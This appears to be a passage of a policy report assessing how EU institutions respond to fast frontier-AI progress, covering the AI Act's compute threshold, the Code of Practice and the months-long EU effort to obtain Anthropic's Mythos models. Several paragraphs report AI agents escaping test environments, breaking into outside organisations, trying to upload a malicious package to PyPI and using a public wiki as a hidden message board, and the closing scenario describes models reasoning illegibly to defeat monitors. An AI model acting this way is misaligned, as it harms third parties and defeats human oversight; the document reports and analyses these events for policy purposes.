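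Forecasters have struggled to predict the trend even a few months ahead. In early 2026 Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was too low. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argued around the same time that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets.

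Naam's comparison with internal data from OpenAI and Google suggested that a longer horizon does not translate directly into more useful work. Kinniment and colleagues add that AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure, so the figures for the longest horizons are the least reliable.

A law also does not go out of date with every new release, just as a speed limit still applies to faster cars. The Act's duties cover models that did not exist in 2021. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later and reached political agreement in December 2023, 20 months before the duties began. Over those 20 months, time horizons grew by a factor of about 7 at the slower rate, or 26 at the faster one. Counting from the agreement is probably the fairer way to judge whether the rules were already out of date when they took effect.

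### Data-centre permits

The time it takes to build a data centre is better compared with the growth of training compute than with time horizons. The Commission estimates that developers often wait more than 48 months for permits. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run will use 625 times as much compute after four years (5^4).

The building may still be useful, because a building permit mostly concerns land, noise, water and energy, and a company can order its chips much later. The more serious risk is that the electricity connection or cooling system will be too small for the chips on sale four years later. If the company then has to change its plans substantially, it may need new approvals.

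Under the next EU budget, a company that applied for a permit in January 2028 and waited 48 months could start building in January 2032, with three of the budget's seven years left. Extra EU money would do little to get that site running sooner unless governments also shortened the permit process.

### The 2028–2034 budget

Over the seven years of an EU budget, this kind of extrapolation stops giving useful numbers. If the longest time horizon is 16 hours today, growth of 4,096 times would give a horizon of about 65,500 hours, or 33 years of full-time work by one person. Growth of 930,000 times would give more than 7,000 years. Nobody could measure such a horizon by timing people. EU negotiators cannot sensibly plan for a particular number, but they can expect the AI of 2034 to be very different from today's.

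The Commission proposed the next EU budget in July 2025, so spending in 2034 will follow a framework it drafted nine years earlier. It proposed the current budget in May 2018, a month before OpenAI presented its first GPT model.

In October 2026, while governments were negotiating the next budget, 59 leaders in science, technology and business published The54's open letter. The signatories include the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the heads of ElevenLabs, Lovable and DeepL, which make AI tools for speech, programming and translation (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*). They warn that anything this budget omits will have to wait until 2035. They ask for a dedicated AI allocation within the planned European Competitiveness Fund and the next research programme, large enough to attract several times as much private investment. Until that money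 is available, they want the EU to spend its existing IT budgets on European AI providers.

The letter asks for funding "at a scale visible from Washington and Beijing" but does not name a sum, so negotiators could interpret the request in very different ways. Some signatories run companies that might receive the money. Still, the signatories are right that timing matters, because a programme with no allocation in 2028 would have to take money from other programmes or wait for governments to revise the budget.

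The current budget provides evidence for and against the 2035 warning. The EU designed it before ChatGPT existed but still used it to fund AI factories, mostly by redirecting money within existing programmes. The EU also amended the rules of its supercomputing body so that it could buy computing time from gigafactories. But the EU is relying on the next budget for most of the public money for those gigafactories. Officials could move existing funds towards AI within a few years, but they could not find new money on the scale of the largest projects.

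A budget can allow for fast progress if it leaves some decisions for later. If the EU reserved money in 2027 to buy a particular type of chip in 2033, it would almost certainly choose the wrong one. It could instead reserve money for computing in general and let officials choose the equipment each year. Parliament and national governments would then have less control over how the money was spent, which is one reason they may prefer detailed programmes.

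### Changing the threshold

The AI Act already lets the Commission change certain details of the law through delegated acts, without repeating the full legislative process. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 51 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty, though "when necessary" leaves the Commission some discretion.

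The largest training run of 2025 used about 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold. With fivefold growth, the largest run of 2026 would use 50 times the threshold. The presumption therefore covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If they halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, they have reduced it about 11-fold in the 28 months since the Act entered into force. A developer could now match a model that needed 10^25 operations in August 2024 with about 9 × 10^23, well below the threshold. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but leave more of these capable models below it.

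The Act lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. A company whose model is above the threshold must notify the AI Office within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not present a systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission explained in guidelines issued shortly before the duties began that the company has to show this from the model's capabilities.

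Case-by-case decisions take staff time, and there may soon be many of them. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Two months earlier, an internal Commission note had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since.

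The procedure for changing the threshold is fast enough. In the full six months allowed for objections, the largest training run would grow only about 2.2-fold at the current rate, so a new threshold with some margin could last a year or more. Most of the delay has come from deciding whether to change the threshold and by how much. One reason to hesitate is that companies plan large training runs well in advance and want to know which rules will apply. Another is that a threshold that is too high could release the developer of a dangerous model from its duties.

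### Alerts from the scientific panel

Independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a risk that its officials have missed. The Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 members, which can issue a "qualified alert". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, after informing a board of national representatives, but it does not have to.

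An alert needs no new law or change to the threshold, so it could be the EU's fastest response to an unexpected model. Suppose a small company releases a model that needed little compute but can find serious flaws in banking software. Panel members could test it and alert the AI Office, which could ask the company for documents or access to the model long before the Commission amended any rules.

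In mid-2025 the Commission planned to rely on such alerts during the year before it could enforce the duties, according to MLex. But it had not yet chosen the panel that would issue them. It appointed the 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), two months before its enforcement powers began. As a result, nobody could issue alerts for ten of those twelve months. No alert since then is publicly known.

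### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it with advice from industry and civil society. Its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security describe how companies can meet the Act's duties. Companies can comply in another way, but they would have to convince the AI Office that it was good enough.

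Revising the Code is easier than amending the Act, and the Omnibus has simplified the legal process further. It removed the Commission's option of formally approving a code through an implementing act, a procedure that involves national governments. Companies can still rely on a code that passes an official assessment of its adequacy. There is no sign yet of a revised Code.

The Code can also become stricter without a revision, because it requires safety frameworks, evaluations and risk estimates to be "at least state-of-the-art". If one laboratory developed a better test for whether a model was hiding its abilities, the AI Office could expect other laboratories to use a test at least as good. How well this works will depend on whether officials notice such improvements and insist on them.

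In a 2025 article, the AI Futures Project argued that the Code was an incremental but important improvement. It reasoned that a company might one day have only weeks to decide whether to let a powerful and poorly understood AI system take over its research. A company that had to write a safety plan in those weeks would probably do it badly, and may have strong financial reasons not to stop. It would have a better chance of making a good decision if it had already settled what evidence it needed, who would assess that evidence and who could say no.

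Several of the Code's requirements fit this argument. Companies must consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. When the article appeared, no company's own policy covered all four. Companies must also bring in qualified outsiders to evaluate frontier models, and give specific employees the responsibility and resources to manage severe risks.

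Other requirements should help the EU prepare. Companies have to forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk and share those forecasts with the AI Office. They must report on their security and on serious incidents, in some cases within days. They must also send their evaluation results for each new frontier model on the EU market within three weeks of its release. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. At that pace, the next model could arrive before the report on the last one is due.

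The AI Futures Project expects the EU to lose influence as AI becomes more powerful. A company close to building AGI might care less about European sales and be willing to pay a fine of 3% of its turnover. It might also keep its best models for its own research, in which case the Code would require much less reporting. But the company would probably keep its safety team, threat models and security measures, because it would need them itself. Documents it had written for the AI Office would also be ready if the US government suddenly asked for them.

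This is a plausible case, but the article was written about a year before the Commission could enforce the Act. It shows what the Code would require of companies, not how well they have complied. Some of them already had safety policies and would have improved them without the Code. The Code probably helps most at companies that had done little planning, provided they take the work seriously rather than writing reports just to satisfy a regulator.

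## Can European authorities see new models early enough to act?

Most of the safety information that companies must give the AI Office arrives once a model is on the EU market. To see a model earlier, a government needs skilled testers and a developer willing to give them access. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The first EU body known to have tested a Mythos model did not get access to one until September, about five months after Anthropic announced the preview.

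### Staff, money and mandates

The table compares the bodies that would examine a new frontier model.

| Body | Money | Staff | Security role | Access to Mythos in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46 million (2025 figure) | Over 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (June 2026) | Supervises developers; no defence or intelligence role | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million at first; £120 million more in October 2026 | Over 150 (early 2025) | Tests models for security risks from inside government | Early access |
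| France: INESIA | No separate budget confirmed | Drawn from existing bodies | Steered partly by the prime minister's defence and security secretariat | None known |
| Germany: several agencies | Unconfirmed for frontier AI | Unconfirmed | Mainly with the federal cybersecurity agency | None known |

The 2025 budget figures, which come from Negele and colleagues, are hard to compare because the £100 million was start-up funding rather than a yearly budget, and the AI Office must also promote AI research and adoption. But almost all of the UK institute's money is for studying advanced AI, and the Treasury's extra £120 million has probably widened the gap.

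The AI Office started small and has grown quickly. In early 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, with only around 30 of them working specifically on the AI Act. By August 2026 the two units responsible for AI regulation and for the risks of the most advanced models together had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to those units in 2027, which would bring them to roughly 111. By comparison, a report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

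Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a Polish member of the European Parliament in June that most of the AI Office's safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office has also attracted some well-known researchers. Jan Brauner, from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, was the safety unit's first staff member (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). The Oxford professor Alessandro Abate became its chief scientific adviser in 2026.

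Hiring rules make it harder for the AI Office to recruit more people who can test frontier models. The office is filling its new posts with contract staff on the EU's standard pay scales, and applicants normally have to be EU citizens. This excludes many of the British and American researchers who have tested such models before. The UK's AI Security Institute can pay technical specialists more than ordinary civil service grades allow, though still much less than a leading laboratory would.

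France set up INESIA, its national institute for evaluating and securing AI, in early 2025 as a network rather than a new agency. It links the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. Such a network can start work quickly and has close ties to the security services, but its experts also have other jobs. Germany divides the work further. Its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has much of the technical expertise, while the government chose the Federal Network Agency to coordinate national supervision under the AI Act.

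LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that in April 2026, after the Mythos episode had begun, some AI Office officials told Politico that the office was understaffed and lacked the authority within the EU hierarchy to respond to a major crisis.

### Two months of asking for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. The company gave the model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Most were American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences in the same way.

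The table counts the days from the announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event | What EU bodies had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Public information |
| 17 April | 10 | Commission confirms talks with Anthropic | No access |
| 6 May | 29 | AI Office and EU cybersecurity officials appear before Parliament | An analysis made without access |
| 13 May | 36 | UK institute reports on a newer version of Mythos | No access |
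| 28 May | 51 | Commission officials due in San Francisco to ask for access | No access |
| 1 June | 55 | Anthropic's offer to the EU's cybersecurity agency becomes public | An offer, with conditions to settle |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5, the public version |
| 12 June | 66 | US government restricts both models | Neither model |
| 1 July | 85 | Anthropic restores both models | Fable 5 again |
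| 2 August | 117 | AI Office can compel developers to give access | Fable 5 |
| 1 September | 147 | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 | Not yet known to have any Mythos model |
| 10 September | 156 | Commission confirms access to Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, but not 5.1 |

Britain could say something useful about Claude Mythos Preview almost at once because it had results from older models for comparison. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that the AI Security Institute had run the same cyber tests on AI models since 2023. Some are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and others are simulated attacks that take many steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the multi-step attacks.

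Five weeks later the institute had tested a newer version, which completed a simulation called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and another called "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute also had to revise its estimate of how fast AI's cyber capabilities were doubling, from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though this may be a one-time jump.

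The Commission had much less information. On 17 April its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was in talks with Anthropic about models that were not yet available in the EU. He pointed out that Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, which obliged it to assess and reduce risks even from a service it might never offer in Europe (Landauro (2026), in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). But this obligation did not entitle the EU to a copy of the model.

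At a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, said her office's analysis had found significant capabilities in Mythos. She expected other models to catch up soon and confirmed that the talks had not produced access. Anthropic did not attend the hearing, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. By 11 May the Commission had met the company four or five times. The Commission could not yet demand anything, but Regnier said it would ensure access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

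Britain had the model and the EU did not for at least two reasons. One was that the US government, Schaefer reported, opposed wider access on security grounds. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that any EU access would probably need US approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. The other reason was trust. The Cambridge researcher Harry Law suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity", while the UK institute had a proven record. Both explanations fit the dates, but neither company nor government has published enough to show which mattered more.

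OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the same week in May, along with security briefings from its engineers. This was partly a commercial opportunity, since helping European governments while a rival held back might win their business. But it also shows that an American laboratory could offer the EU a powerful cyber model that spring.

Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). In *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, Dubois and Murgia (2026) describe this as the first expansion of access outside the US and the UK, which implies that French and German agencies had not had the model either. ENISA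 told Dubois and Murgia that it was still agreeing the conditions. The same week, Anthropic extended Mythos to another 150 companies in 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements first, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

### The US restriction in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, to approved partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for "any foreign national", and American customers lost access as well. The Brennan Center notes that the department relied on its export control powers. On 27 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026), and both models returned on 1 July.

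A European company that adopted Fable 5 on launch day could use it for three days, then lost access for 19 days. The EU could not legally prevent this, because the AI Act can neither force a company to supply a model nor overrule a US export order. Britain's good relationship with Anthropic might not have protected Britain either, because the order, as worded, also covered British nationals.

The episode also shows how fast a government can act when it already has a broad legal power. The US acted three days after the release, while the EU was still negotiating for a model announced in April. But acting this fast had a drawback, since the order cut off ordinary users along with potential attackers. The government lifted it within three weeks.

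### The July cybersecurity plan

On 7 July, 91 days after the Mythos announcement and six days after the models returned, the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Member states had pressed for a strategy since April, and the US restriction made it more urgent, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new Action Plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. Three months is quick for a Commission strategy, and one reason for the speed is that the plan proposed no new legislation (The Record, *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*).

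The plan has nine measures in three groups, the first of which aims to make frontier AI safe and available for European cybersecurity. The Commission wants to get better at evaluating models before they enter the EU market, and to work with ENISA on a framework for secure access to advanced AI. It also plans a secure platform where organisations in energy, transport, healthcare, finance and public administration could test AI tools (Security Delta's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*). A power company, for example, might use it to look for flaws in a copy of its control software without exposing the real network.

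The other measures aim to prepare defenders and build European tools. ENISA was to issue guidance on AI-powered threats from the third quarter of 2026, according to European Outdoor Group's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission will also run a contest for AI systems that strengthen cybersecurity, and it expects companies to develop them using the AI factories and, later, the gigafactories (European Commission, 2026).

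Several of these measures need a frontier model, and the leading ones are American. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations that depend on negotiated access to such models. The access framework could still save time if ENISA and the AI Office agreed standard terms for storing a model, vetting staff and reporting flaws, because they would not have to settle these with each developer for each release. But a developer could refuse, and the US government could forbid it to agree.

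European alternatives will take longer. The French company Mistral AI lags well behind the leading American laboratories, and the first gigafactories should open around the second half of 2028. At least until then, the plan's promise of advanced AI for European defenders depends largely on American companies and the US government.

Some of the plan can go ahead without Anthropic granting access to a new model. This part builds on existing laws, including the NIS2 directive, which sets cybersecurity rules for important organisations such as hospitals and energy suppliers. By May 2026 only 21 of the 27 member states had written the directive into national law. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told Parliament that the debate should not be "all about Mythos" and that Europe also had to do the basics.

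### New powers, and a model in September

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model if the developer's documents are not enough or the scientific panel raises an alert. That access can include the source code, and in extreme cases the office can order the developer to withdraw the model from the EU. According to Lawfare, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" first and make any resulting promises legally binding. A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers can face a fine (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

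On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The power to demand access comes from Article 92 of the AI Act and belongs to the Commission, not ENISA. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents the testing as part of Article 55, but that article sets out developers' obligations. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, so the company probably gave access voluntarily, though the Commission's approaching powers may have encouraged it to.

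By then ENISA's version was already out of date. Mythos 5.1, which had better cyber capabilities, had come out nine days earlier, and the agency still had no access to it. The risks also became less theoretical around the same time, when Anthropic disclosed that a badly configured test had let Mythos 5 reach the open internet, where it tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library used by programmers around the world.

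Of the 156 days, 55 passed before Anthropic made an offer that became public, and ENISA then waited another 101 for the model. The US restriction directly accounts for only 19 of those 101 days, though it may have disrupted the negotiations for longer. Most of the delay came after Anthropic had agreed in principle, while the company and ENISA were settling conditions. ENISA could shorten that stage by preparing secure facilities and vetted staff in advance. It is less clear that more legal power would have helped, since the AI Office already had its new powers for the last 39 days.

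A leading laboratory would have released two models in 156 days at the median pace of early 2026. Over the same period, AI's cyber capabilities would have slightly more than doubled, based on the UK institute's February estimate.

### When the danger comes before release

Access to a finished model would not help with every problem, because some arise during testing. In tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, October 2026). Virkkunen said the first requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitored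 the use of their models, and security, including whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

Lawyers disagree about how much power the AI Office has over these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the exemption applies here, the AI Office has the least power over a model when early warning would be most valuable. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is clearly operating outside the laboratory. However, the developers never intended a real-world test, and it's not obvious that lawmakers had accidents in mind, so a court may eventually have to decide whether the exemption applies.

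The AI Office had started with broader and more routine questions. On 24 August, 22 days after its powers began, it sent developers a "Simple request for information", with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office. The requests were a sensible way to find out who had prepared for the rules, but not a rapid response to a particular danger.

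Officials also depend on companies to tell them when something goes wrong. On 5 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said the company had filed an incident report, but would not say when. The AI Act requires such reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. On 11 September outside researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software library.

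### Would earlier access have changed anything?

Early access to Mythos would have helped Europe only if someone could have acted on what the model found. Suppose ENISA had received it on 7 April and used it to discover a serious flaw in software that hospitals use. ENISA would have had to warn the manufacturer, which would have needed time to write and test a fix. Each hospital would then have had to install the fix, and one that takes six months to update its systems would still have been exposed in September.

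Europe also benefited from American companies' access. If Apple used Mythos to find and fix a flaw in its phones, European owners received the same update. Europe probably lost out most on software that few Americans use, such as a national payroll system or a program for German local councils, because nobody in Project Glasswing had much reason to check it. European banks also rely on a lot of ageing software, and an attacker who found a flaw they shared could hit many of them at once. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer this was one reason the banks were among the most alarmed.

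Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, thought the danger was manageable. He told Parliament that companies were already using less sophisticated AI models to patch their systems successfully, and that frontier AI was not "security's doomsday", although he expected a few painful years. If he is right, five months without Mythos slowed Europe somewhat in finding flaws but did not leave it defenceless.

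None of the accounts of the episode identifies an attack on Europe that earlier access would have prevented. That is only weak evidence that the delay was harmless, since victims often discover a breach months later and may never learn which tools the attacker used. Britain had the model from the start, but comparing its damage from cyberattacks with Europe's would not isolate the effect of early testing, because Britain also had a longer-established testing institute and different laws.

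Mythos was also an unusual model released in unusual circumstances. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US government over military uses of its AI, the White House took a close interest in who received the model, and the AI Office's powers had not yet taken effect. Negotiations over OpenAI's models went more smoothly in the same months. The next test may therefore go faster, particularly if ENISA can reuse the terms it has agreed with Anthropic. It could also go much worse if the US government bars all foreign agencies from seeing a model.

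## Do the strategies match the pace, according to those who have assessed them?

Like ENISA's wait for Mythos, most broader assessments suggest that Europe's plans are too small or too slow for the pace of frontier AI. The evidence is thinner than the number of assessments suggests. It consists of a literature review, a survey of 29 people, a summary of an expert meeting and a work of fiction. Two people helped write both the review and the fiction. Several critics agree that the EU is slow but doubt that AI will transform whole economies within years.

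### Awareness, position and plans

The broadest assessment is the December 2025 study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations. Between July and November 2025, Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 academic papers, government reports and industry analyses. This was a narrative review, in which researchers choose and weigh sources largely by judgement. The core review covered only publications in English, so it may have missed debates in French, German or Polish.

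The researchers asked whether European governments understand how fast frontier AI is moving, whether Europe has the resources to compete or anything to bargain with, and whether its strategies would hold up if AI advanced faster than expected. In the strategies, they looked at goals, funding, coordination and how quickly officials could change course.

Negele and colleagues judged Britain to be well ahead of the EU in understanding the technology. Using information from a British government source, they estimated that at least 300 people at the AI Security Institute and its parent ministry were working on AI policy and tracking AI progress. Germany had no comparable institute, and many of its best-qualified researchers worked in Silicon Valley or for other countries' institutes. Negele and colleagues thought this weakness might be easier to fix than the others, because Europe has the experts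 and governments mainly need to decide to hire them.

Europe's competitive position looked worse. The table gives some of the study's main indicators and the period each one describes.

| Indicator | Finding | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI supercomputing power | US about 75%, China 14%, EU nearly 5% | 2025 |
| Lag of the best European models | 6 to 12 months | 2025 |
| Notable AI models produced | US 40, China 15, Europe 3 (without Google DeepMind) | 2024 |
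| EU share of world investment in AI start-ups | About 6% | First half of 2024 |
| Industrial electricity price | 158% higher in the EU than in the US | 2023 |
| Top AI researchers working in continental Europe | 8% of the world total | 2022 |

The 5% figure is uncertain because the underlying dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers, and it covers government machines better than private ones. Much of Europe's supercomputing is public, so the EU's true share may be lower. A United Nations panel gave similar figures in July 2026, although it may have used some of the same data. According to The Next Web (2026), the panel put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at roughly 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else.

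The estimated lag of 6 to 12 months depends on one company, France's Mistral AI. Its Magistral Medium model scored 75.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 85.1% for China's DeepSeek V3.1 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. If METR's time horizon doubles every 129 days, a model 6 to 12 months behind can handle tasks only about a third to a seventh as long. The difference in revenue was much larger. OpenAI had annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, while Mistral expected about $60 million for the whole year.

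Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Negele and colleagues doubted that Europe could use this leverage freely. ASML depends on American technology and staff, and Europe depends on the United States for defence, cloud services and energy. A European threat to withhold the machines could therefore prompt a more damaging American response.

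The study found that the strategies had become more ambitious but were "not yet matched to the pace and scale" of competition between the leading AI powers. The five gigafactories planned at the time would have had about 500,000 advanced chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025. Responsibility for the plans was spread across several Commission departments and 27 governments, which did not share a set of assumptions about how AI would develop.

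Parts of the study are out of date. The EU now plans up to seven gigafactories, but has lowered their minimum size and pushed back their opening. The AI Office has hired many more people. The study's description of the Franco-German Frontier AI Initiative as "well-funded" now looks too generous, and the researchers acknowledged that its sponsors had disclosed no details. The study's window for AGI, 2030 to 2040 or earlier, predates METR's finding that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. If the AI Futures Project is right about what this finding implies, Europe's plans are further behind than the study suggested.

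### What surveyed experts expect

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025), a study by the think tank Demos Helsinki, looked at law rather than computing power. It used a Policy Delphi. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the group responded and answer again, usually until they approach a consensus. A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them.

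The researchers invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, making 29 people in all, as some answered only one. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profit organisations. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

In the first round, 18 of 22 people (81%) thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. The other four were neutral. Nearly everyone considered this outcome undesirable.

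The written comments varied more. One expert argued that laws don't have to keep pace with technology, because their purpose is to set values that new products must respect. Another pointed out that the AI Act took years to write and that many people still thought it rushed. Waiting is also risky, because a product may be much harder to change once millions of people depend on it.

In the second round, experts scored ways to keep European AI rules useful as the technology changed. They gave the highest score to enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities, followed by updating the rules through delegated acts, and the lowest to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Two years later, the top two answers look sensible because the AI Office has struggled to recruit people who can test frontier models and the Commission does not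 appear to have used its delegated powers to change the AI Act's compute threshold.

Four-fifths of the second-round experts opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. This result depends more on who was on the panel, since a panel with more than one person from industry might have answered differently.

The study is also less of a forecast than the 81% figure suggests. The experts answered before the AI Act entered into force and before OpenAI released o1. Ojanen and colleagues did not show them the full first-round results, and seven of the 19 people in the second round were new, so the study cannot show whether the experts would have changed their minds after seeing each other's answers. Only 9% had expected governments to severely restrict large models over safety concerns in the next few years, and the researchers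 later counted this low expectation among the findings that events had supported. But in June 2026 the US government cut off access to two leading models, although only for 19 days.

The AI Office's Expert Forum gathered a larger group, of more than 100 experts, when the technology was much further along. The European Commission held the meeting in April 2026, and anyone interested could apply by sending a written statement. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak frankly, but it also keeps readers from knowing whether a recommendation came from an independent researcher or from a company that would benefit from it. The AI Office's summary doesn't give the number of experts who supported each view.

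According to the European Commission, the experts noted that frontier models had struggled with basic tasks about three years earlier but were now becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. They thought Europe should first make itself more attractive to private investors through better access to growth capital, clearer rules on training data, and conditions that attract and keep skilled people. Some also wanted public money for risky projects in which Europe might take the lead, including alternatives to today's models.

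Their warning that the next one to two years could be decisive is hard to evaluate, because the summary does not explain what Europe could no longer do afterwards. If they are right, most new data centres would come too late to help, because permits alone often take longer than that. Within two years, Europe could realistically hire people, sign contracts, use existing sites better and speed up projects that already have permits.

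### A story about falling behind

*Europe 2031* (2026) uses fiction to give a similar warning. Its eight authors include Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker, who also worked on the RAND Europe study, so the two works do not independently confirm each other. The group also included investors in European AI companies. They did most of the work in their free time, with limited funding from the Arq Foundation, where Juijn works, and none from the AI industry. They say the kind of future the story describes is plausible enough to take very seriously, though the story is not a prediction.

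Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) describes Europe 2031 as an 18,000-word scenario that follows a Commission official who cannot get her bosses to take AI seriously. The scenario opens with real events from January 2025 and continues into an imagined future. The table is based on Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026).

| Year | What happens in the story |
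|---|---|
| 2027 | Criminals use a freely available model as capable as Mythos for a wave of ransomware attacks. Organisations that had switched to weaker European AI suffer most. The US and China then ban open frontier models. |
| 2028 | AI models stop reasoning in language that people can read, which defeats regulators' monitoring tools. Under American pressure, the Netherlands stops selling older ASML machines to China and gets nothing in return. |
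| 2029 | The US rations frontier AI by country and halves the computing power that most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. EU governments cannot agree to retaliate. |
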